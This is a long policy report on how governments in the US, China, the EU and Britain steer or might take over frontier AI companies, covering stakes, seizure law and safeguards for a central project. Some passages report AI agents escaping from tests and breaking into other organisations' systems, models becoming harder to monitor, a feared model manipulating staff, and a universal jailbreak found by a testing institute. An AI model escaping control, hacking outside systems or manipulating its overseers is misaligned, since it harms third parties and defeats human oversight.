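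The Force seems to have no power to license a model or fine a company. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that it would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk and recommend improvements under existing authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that Congress has not authorised it.

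The Force's members have considerable power in their other jobs, however. The FTC can investigate the companies, the Pentagon can exclude them from contracts, and Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the one that decides which models the June release framework covers. A company would hesitate to decline their invitation. The Force could also prepare a section 708 agreement more easily than most bodies, because it includes the FTC chairman, whom the section requires officials to consult. So far, its only known work with the companies has been meetings, such as the one in December that set the Accord's dates.

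### Why the president refuses to slow down

Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he thinks the United States must stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he has said. Clayton argues that the country will be better able to deal with AI's dangers if it develops the technology first. Trump also expects AI to produce "unbelievable growth", and spending on data centres has already lifted the economy and the stock market. A slowdown might put at risk investment that the government badly wants, a concern Charles Lindblom would have recognised.

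The argument about China has some force. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a six-month American pause could erase the lead. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It wants a pause to include labs in several countries, and has warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

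But Chinese developers have made some of their progress by distilling American models, so they might slow down if American companies released new models later or to fewer customers. A researcher at the Institute for Progress is studying whether limited releases could partly rebuild the American lead. The American companies would have to coordinate, because a Chinese lab needs access to only one leading model. An agreement to delay releases could therefore serve the president's own aim, whereas a halt to training would be much harder to reconcile with it.

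Clayton's argument also depends on the leader using its lead to make AI safer. A company a few months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, which leaves little time for extra tests if that rival will not wait. Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

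## Could a government take over a frontier AI company?

A government that ran the country's only frontier AI project would not have to persuade rival companies to slow down together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of such a project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States to have one in some form by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could safely handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or keep it from foreign spies. He thought the companies might join more or less willingly rather than be seized, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

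The main rival forecast, from the same year, was "soft nationalisation", in which officials would combine many policy tools, add stronger ones as their worries about national security grew, and take ownership only as a last resort. Belfield prefers a third arrangement, with the United States and its allies training the largest models together with private companies.

Some people want outright public ownership. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control.

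### How the soft nationalisation forecast has done

| Tool in the forecast | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Voluntary testing agreements with all five major developers | Hit |
| Contracts and joint research | Pentagon contracts and the Genesis Mission | Hit, but an easy one |
| Control over customers | The export directive against Anthropic; a reported say over early users | Hit |
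| Limits on dangerous uses | Pentagon pressure on Anthropic to drop its own limits | Wrong direction |
| Reports on training runs | End of the federal requirement; state laws in its place | Miss at federal level |
| Approval of training runs | None | Miss |
| Control of computing power | Tighter export rules, but no caps or permits for American developers | Half right |
| Control of staff | An 18-day ban on Anthropic's foreign employees using two models | Mostly a miss |
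| Compulsory security standards | Voluntary promises in the Accord | Miss |
| Board seats and approval of executives | None | Miss |
| Government shareholdings | Intel and dozens of other companies, but no frontier developer | Half right |
| Special taxes or profit caps | A share of Nvidia's chip sales to China, but nothing from developers | Mostly a miss |

The forecast was right about access to models and mostly wrong about the management of companies. It set no deadlines, so some of the predictions that have not come true still may. But government control has not grown steadily. The federal reporting requirement ended in January 2025, and the toughest measure of 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

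The forecast also assumed that the government would press for control. On 30 November 2026, however, Dario Amodei suggested that officials should have the authority to block training runs or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't.

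A more basic problem is that many of these tools are ordinary regulation. Drug companies need approval to sell their products, and government examiners work inside large banks, but few people would call either industry nationalised. A forecast is hard to prove wrong if any of a dozen kinds of tool counts in its favour. Its riskiest claim is that the government won't take ownership while weaker tools are enough. That claim has held so far, but Aschenbrenner's prediction hasn't been disproved either, because its date has not arrived.

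The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards a harder takeover: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Milder versions of the first and third have already happened. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the National Security Agency reportedly came to use it. The government responded with voluntary tests and an export directive, which suggests it would seize a company only after something much worse.

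### What American law allows

The main legal precedent is the Steel Seizure case of 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and after eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

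Truman had argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers. The Court held that he still needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize companies in labour disputes. Later courts have treated a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson as the standard test. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

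No law clearly authorises the government to seize an AI company. The Defense Production Act originally allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether access to a model counts as "articles or materials".

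A president might instead try to take the computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government claim so much computing power that nobody else could do a frontier training run. The companies would keep their names and shareholders but fall behind the frontier. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

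Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which normally means market value. OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in a November 2026 funding round, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed. Buying both would cost about three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. Taking only the model weights would still require compensation, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

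Governments usually don't have to compensate a company for rules that only reduce its value, unless the effect is extreme, so officials have a strong financial reason to prefer the tools in the table to buying the company. Belfield adds that a takeover could damage the whole stock market, since technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value when he wrote in 2024.

Even a lawful and fully paid takeover might fail, because the government can't force civilian researchers to keep working for it. Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, so a buyout would make many of them rich and remove a reason to stay. Belfield expects tight government security to drive people away too. Staff on secret projects often work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, need permission to travel, and answer questions about their finances and sex lives. Some sites admit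 only citizens.

A government that wants a model it fully controls can use an open-weight model, which is cheaper than taking over a company. As Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, no supplier can withdraw a copy the state already holds. However, his claim that open models have reached the frontier looks too strong given the British and American tests of Kimi K3. A stored copy also falls further behind with each new release unless the government has researchers who can improve it.

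### Railways and Intel

A government can control a company without owning it. In December 1917 President Wilson took over most American railways because congestion was holding up war supplies. Unlike Truman, he acted under a law Congress had passed the year before. The owners kept their property, and Congress guaranteed them their average operating income from the three years to June 1917. The government ran the railways as one system, which relieved the congestion, and handed them back in March 1920 after losing more than $1 billion.

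These terms would suit an AI company badly. Past income is a poor guide to the value of a company growing so fast, and OpenAI has no operating income to guarantee. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. The railways' most valuable assets were tracks and trains, whereas an AI company depends heavily on employees, who could resign after a takeover.

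The government's stake in Intel is almost the reverse, because it brought ownership with little control. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The market price was $24.80. The $8.9 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. (Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, gives the total as $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion that Intel had already received.)

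The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It did get the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business fell below 51%. That right discourages Intel from selling its factories, but gives officials no say over what the factories make.

The stake has been an extremely good investment. It was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. By then, the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, totaling about $30 billion in investment. Analysts say the legal authority for many of these deals is untested. Intel warned its investors that having the government as a shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, a risk that an AI company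 with many foreign customers would share.

A "golden share", a special share with a veto over particular decisions, gives a government much more control for less money. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker, and it lets the president block plant closures and a headquarters move. In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim mentions proposals for golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is at risk. A veto over releases would give the government a power it has so far had to improvise from export law.

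### Proposals for a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic

No frontier developer is known to have agreed to give or sell the US government a stake. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other companies that benefit from AI, and give every citizen a share. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the leading AI companies hand over 50% of their shares to a public fund, according to the Bulgarian news site investor.bg. The companies would presumably claim compensation, unless the courts accepted the transfer as a tax.

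Other details come from unnamed sources. Thubron cites a report that senior officials held preliminary talks with major AI companies about voluntarily giving shares to the government. Sam Altman had reportedly suggested the idea to President Trump in 2025, while Anthropic was not involved. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described a possible 5% stake in OpenAI. Trump has confirmed his interest but has not committed himself, telling *TIME* "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

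Plans for a full takeover are much vaguer. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at all mental work. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning. No public document sets out how or when the government would seize a company.

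A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation, about twice what the administration has invested in all its other deals. Critics object that the government would be regulating a company it partly owned. If officials delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the public would lose $6.25 billion on paper. Rivals would also have reason to doubt that officials were treating them fairly. A fund with equal stakes in every developer would remove the favouritism but give the government a financial interest in the whole industry's growth.

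A government could most easily take control of a company in financial trouble. In 2009 the US government acquired about 60% of General Motors in return for rescuing it, and later sold the shares at a loss of roughly $11 billion. OpenAI can still raise money easily, but it is losing so much that it might have to accept similar terms if investors lost confidence.

### One project or several?

Belfield ranks three ways of organising frontier development from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

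| | Private companies | US government project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Keeping the peace | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, most of the projects he compares don't exist, and the one that comes out best is the one he favours. The judgements are still useful because they separate objections that people often treat as one.

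A single American project would end the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful competitor would overtake it. But it might make the race with China worse. Belfield thinks a rival state would see a national project as a security threat, and might cut corners to keep up or threaten force. He expects an allied project to frighten China less, because it would be hard to plan a surprise attack while consulting several governments.

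A state can impose vetting and physical protection that a company would struggle to get its staff to accept, and it would have fewer sites to guard. But the Manhattan Project had these advantages, and Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. If the country had only one project, a single spy could give away all of its most advanced work.

The argument about error depends on whether people could recover from a mistake. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of making a catastrophic one, independently of the others:

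Chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

A central project would then be safer as long as its chance of catastrophe was below 9.6%, even if it was less careful than any single company. If mistakes are recoverable, several developers have the advantage, because they try different methods and can find faults in one another's work. A secret project has fewer outsiders to correct it. Belfield blames secrecy for some Cold War panics, such as the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

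The most serious objection to a national project is that it would concentrate power. It would put the most capable models under one president, who might misuse them against political opponents, and there would be no private supplier able to refuse, the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent here too, since its leaders hid its funding from Congress and even from the vice president. Private development also concentrates power, in a few executives whom nobody elected, but they have competitors and have to obey the law.

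Belfield's partnership would spread this power among several governments. It would start with a pilot project and, if that went well, buy a growing share of the best chips until private developers joined it. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which ran far over budget but let allies share the costs and get access according to their contributions. But he expects the United States to host the computing clusters and make the final decisions. Allies would lose bargaining power once they had paid for a cluster, much like Vernon's mining companies, though they would regain some whenever the project needed new chips from Taiwan or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

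The partnership looks less likely now than in 2024. Belfield thought clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would force even the largest companies to bet their future on a single project, which would give them a reason to share the cost. The largest companies have since planned to spend on that scale alone. The White House also reportedly wants to test new models before Britain does, which suggests little interest in building them jointly.

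### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for any central project, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. The features are protected channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, internal audits, a team to plan for foreign threats, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on how much of the project's research AI systems may do.

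Under her pause rules, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the pause might then have an hour to justify it to the project's risk and compliance teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and finally the board.

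The board would also vote before training began, after the initial training, before any internal use, and before the model got access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to show that continuing was safe, and the project could continue only if a supermajority approved. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members could stop the project.

These rules would reduce the risk of error if people followed them. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses would probably be necessary. A president who had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to ignore the rules. A saboteur could also exploit a rule that lets junior staff stop a training run, so she wants senior approval for anything longer than a short halt.

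The safeguards are weakest against concentration of power. Formally, the president could order a halt but could not force work to continue if the board refused. The strength of that limit in practice would depend largely on who appointed the board members and whether the president could dismiss them. The board would need Congress to give it binding authority, and Congress would then have to supervise work that was mostly secret. Researchers who lost an argument inside the project could still resign, but they would have no other American frontier developer to join.

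## How do China, the European Union and Britain steer AI companies?

China's government could take over an AI company much more easily than the American government could, but it has left its leading developers privately owned and steers them through permits, state money and confidential instructions. The European Union relies on a detailed law. Britain has no such law and depends mostly on being useful to the companies.

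| | China | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state knows | Details of public services before launch, and whatever officials ask for | Developers' documents and incident reports | Results of tests on models that companies share |
| What it can order | Almost anything, in practice | Information, access for testing, fixes, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Very little about models themselves |
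| How quickly | Days for an instruction, months for registration | Weeks for questions, months or years for penalties | Weeks, if the company cooperates |
| Who can appeal | Companies, in theory, but not over security reviews of foreign investment | Companies, in the EU's courts | Companies rarely need to, because they can decline |

### China's permission to launch

Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering them to the public on the mainland. The rule applies to services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. A company assesses its own service, a provincial office examines the results, and the regulator in Beijing makes the final decision. This often takes months. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. An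 app built on somebody else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024, which has since become a national standard, requires developers to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. At least 96% of them must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. A dataset of a billion documents could therefore pass with 40 million that contain those risks. The finished model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit keeps cautious companies from building chatbots that refuse to discuss entire subjects, such as Chinese history.

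Officials learn a lot from registration about what a chatbot will say, but much less about whether it could help someone attack a power station. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese lab, like an American one, can keep a powerful model to itself for months. Officials can ask about such a model privately, but only if they know it exists.

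Chinese regulators can get rival companies to act together far more easily than American regulators can. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, companies stopped several of China's most popular chatbots from answering questions about photographs, to prevent cheating. Nobody published an order, and the companies didn't need to worry about an antitrust suit.

### Chips, shares and passports

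Beijing also tells companies which chips to buy, usually in meetings or phone calls rather than published rules, so companies can't easily challenge the instructions. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, press reports described guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete should remove any foreign ones.

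Small state shareholdings give Chinese officials a say in some of the companies. In 2021 an investor linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. State investors took a similar stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023. The American government owns about 10% of Intel but has no seat on its board.

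Chinese officials have also tried to keep people and companies from leaving the country. In early 2025 they reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, reportedly had to hand in their passports.

In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, for a reported $2 billion or more. Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, but China's commerce ministry began examining the sale within days. In March the press reported that two of the founders could not leave China, and in April the state planning agency ordered the companies to cancel the deal. Chinese law makes security decisions on foreign investment final, so the companies could not appeal in court. Beijing had considerable reach over a company that had moved abroad, but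 its order came four months after the deal was announced and could not undo anything Meta had learned by then.

### What DeepSeek could not be ordered to do

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, which came close to the best American models. According to press reports that August, Chinese officials then encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's to run the finished model, and missed its planned May launch.

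The state got DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips but could not make the chips work. Officials apparently accepted a model that was not entirely Chinese, presumably because having a good one mattered more to them. Huawei's chips have improved since then, so a similar request might succeed today.

Larger companies have bargained more openly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly complained in 2025 that Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work. Several provinces responded with subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. Beijing had in effect set the policy and left local governments to offset its cost to companies. Cities also compete for AI companies. In March 2025 the Beijing-based developer Zhipu raised money from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in less than three weeks. A company that several cities want to attract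 can ask for cheap land, computing power and customers, much as Tesla could in Brandenburg.

The Cairo Review expects officials to respond to a lab that resists them with tighter licensing, compulsory access or direct instructions long before they seize it. It also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. The lack of evidence may partly reflect how little China publishes, but the contrast suggests that a state's power over its companies does not reliably indicate how much its military uses their models.

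### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. The strictest rules are for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach the EU threshold in about three days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

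The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. An executive at the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks having to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

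A developer can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel a fine or change its amount. Suing does not normally suspend the decision, so a company that had to withdraw a model could lose months of European sales even if it won.

The Commission has sources of information besides what developers choose to disclose. Employees and contractors can report problems anonymously to the AI Office. Companies that build products on a developer's model can also complain if they suspect the developer has broken the rules. These companies may notice faults early, but they may not want to annoy a supplier they can't replace.

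### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.) The office asked leading developers about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

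On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If so, a duty to report is not enough, because companies will fail to notice some incidents.

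The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It has not announced any finding that either company broke the AI Act.

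The companies could make a serious legal argument that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the Act's main negotiators, say this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

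The Act partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development as well as from sale and use. The exemption should also matter less when the escaped model is already on sale. But a company could argue that the duty to address development risks begins only once a model reaches the market, and no court has decided the question. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower case, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

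### Can Brussels check the answers?

The EU's AI Office has only about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. An open letter from three civil society groups and others, which Uuk summarises, urges the EU to develop ways to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

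The EU may find it harder to get access to the newest models than to hire people to test them. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, a model whose distribution outside the United States the American government had restricted. An unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission's strongest threat, removing a model from the European market, doesn't work on a model that nobody sells there. A developer under an American export directive might have to break American law to let European officials test its model.

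Political pressure could weaken the Act too. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and proceedings against two of the most important ones would probably provoke him. So far, such pressure has not easily deterred the Commission, which fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026. Google later changed how it displays search results.

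The EU's system is also slow. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and more than four months later the Commission was still reading OpenAI's answers. The US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days but did not publish its reasons. The Commission, by contrast, has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline for the reply, and defend its decisions in court.

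### Britain's influence without a law

Britain's governing Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain still has no law that does so. A 2021 law lets ministers block a foreign takeover of an AI company on security grounds, but Google had already bought DeepMind, the London lab, in 2014. Other laws cover some uses of AI, such as illegal content online, but no British official can require a developer to submit a new model for testing or to delay its release.

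Britain's influence comes mainly from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements. Developers cooperate partly because the institute's researchers find problems their own staff have missed. In September 2025 Anthropic said the institute had found a universal jailbreak in the company's safeguards, and that Anthropic had redesigned them instead of just blocking that one method. A regulator that had the legal power to inspect models but mediocre testers might have achieved less.

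However, the institute has to rely on companies to follow its advice. If it thought a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, Britain would have no legal way to stop the release. Ministers could criticise the company publicly or cancel contracts with it, but Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and being cut off from a leading model would hurt British hospitals and banks.

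Britain also needs Washington's permission, at least informally, to test American models. The White House reportedly wants to test new models first, which would delay the institute's work. The institute can test open-weight models without asking anyone, but these are rarely the most capable. A law would give Britain a right to information about models sold there, but it would not overcome an American export ban.

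### Depending on somebody else's model

Most countries have even less influence than Britain over the models they use. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, companies that used them through the large cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, existing plans for supplier failures had not covered this risk, because the supplier was still working but wasn't allowed to serve its customers. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to keep foreign customers connected, but in June the government's order outweighed this.

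Many governments were already spending heavily on domestic AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five gigafactories would together have fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in America.

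This spending often replaces one kind of dependence with another. About 70% of the national AI projects in an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The chips in their data centres are usually American designs too. Owning the chips still helps in an emergency, because the US government can stop new shipments much more easily than it can switch off chips already running. A foreign government should probably worry less about chips it owns than about a model it uses over the internet.

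Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries give up on training frontier models and instead buy enough computing power to run existing ones for their governments and critical infrastructure. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year from American models, and there is a 10% chance each year that it will lose access for three months. Suppose also that a domestic substitute would preserve 60% of the value:

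Expected loss without a substitute = $10 billion × 0.10 × 3/12 = $250 million a year

Saving from the substitute = $250 million × 0.60 = $150 million a year

On these numbers, a medium-sized country would find the substitute worth buying. A country that gained only $1 billion a year would save $15 million, so it would do better to share the cost with its neighbours. The calculation leaves out the disruption of a sudden cut-off, which could cost a hospital or bank far more than the model is normally worth to it.

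The substitute would most likely be an open-weight model, which no government can switch off. Much everyday cyber defence, such as sorting logs and deciding which faults to fix first, doesn't need the best model, but a country facing skilled attackers would be worse off without frontier models. In the British and American tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading closed models did so about 20 times.

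Relying on open-weight models also makes a country somewhat dependent on China, which could stop its companies from publishing their best models. The United States reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models in July, so both of a country's options might depend on American decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the means to run them, instead of counting on being able to download them later. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country could match a two-year-old frontier model with about an eighth of the original compute, though its attackers might by then be using a much better one.

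A guarantee of access from the United States could in principle solve more of the problem, because it would cover the newest models. But guarantees require concessions. In return for a partnership, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Guarantees are also hard to trust, because the directive of June 2026 initially made no exception for allies, and a later president could withdraw any exception this one grants.

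Europe faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Europe has no comparable option in frontier AI, because a navigation system stays useful for many years after launch, while a frontier model needs a more expensive successor almost immediately. A domestic substitute can still make an American guarantee more reliable, because the threat of a cut-off is weaker against a country that would lose less from it.

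## Do the companies steer the government instead?

Governments get much of their advice about AI from the companies they are trying to steer. This creates a risk of regulatory capture. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about neglected AI risks, defines capture roughly as regulators serving the industry they regulate, or another special interest, instead of the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, says capture can happen without corruption. It also warns of pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies.

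Capture is hard to tell from honest advice, because in both cases a company tells officials something and they act on it. Suppose officials think a proposed rule is as likely to harm the country as not. The companies would object 95% of the time if the rule were harmful, but they would also object 80% of the time if it merely cost them money:

Chance that the rule is harmful, given an objection = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

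The objection should barely change the officials' minds. If it came from someone who would object to a harmless rule only 20% of the time, the chance would rise to 83%. Officials therefore learn more from a company that argues against its own interests, or from a claim that rivals and independent experts can check. A policy looks captured if officials changed it after private conversations with an interested company, didn't check what the company told them, and gave most of the benefit to that company. Even then, the officials may simply have agreed with the company.

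### How companies reach officials

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than regulators. Both are true of AI. CAISI and the National Security Agency give the US government some expertise of its own, but CAISI needs the developers' help to test closed models properly. An agency that uses a model also has a reason to oppose rules that might interrupt its access, although this did not stop the Pentagon from acting against Anthropic.

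People also move between the industry and the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments. Sean Cooksey went the other way, leaving his job as counsel to Vice President JD Vance for the lobbying firm BGR. People like this understand the industry better than most career officials do, but they may share its assumptions or hope to return to it.

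A few executives can lobby the president directly. Lau and colleagues report that the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. When Huang resigned over a personal scandal in November 2026, Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him, and they did so 11 days after he left. The H200 decision fits the description of capture fairly well, since much of the persuasion was private and Nvidia stood to gain the most. But Trump may have believed Huang's argument that export restrictions had not slowed China down, and the government also took a quarter of the revenue from the sales.

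### Who changed the June order?

The order on frontier models that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 went through at least three versions.

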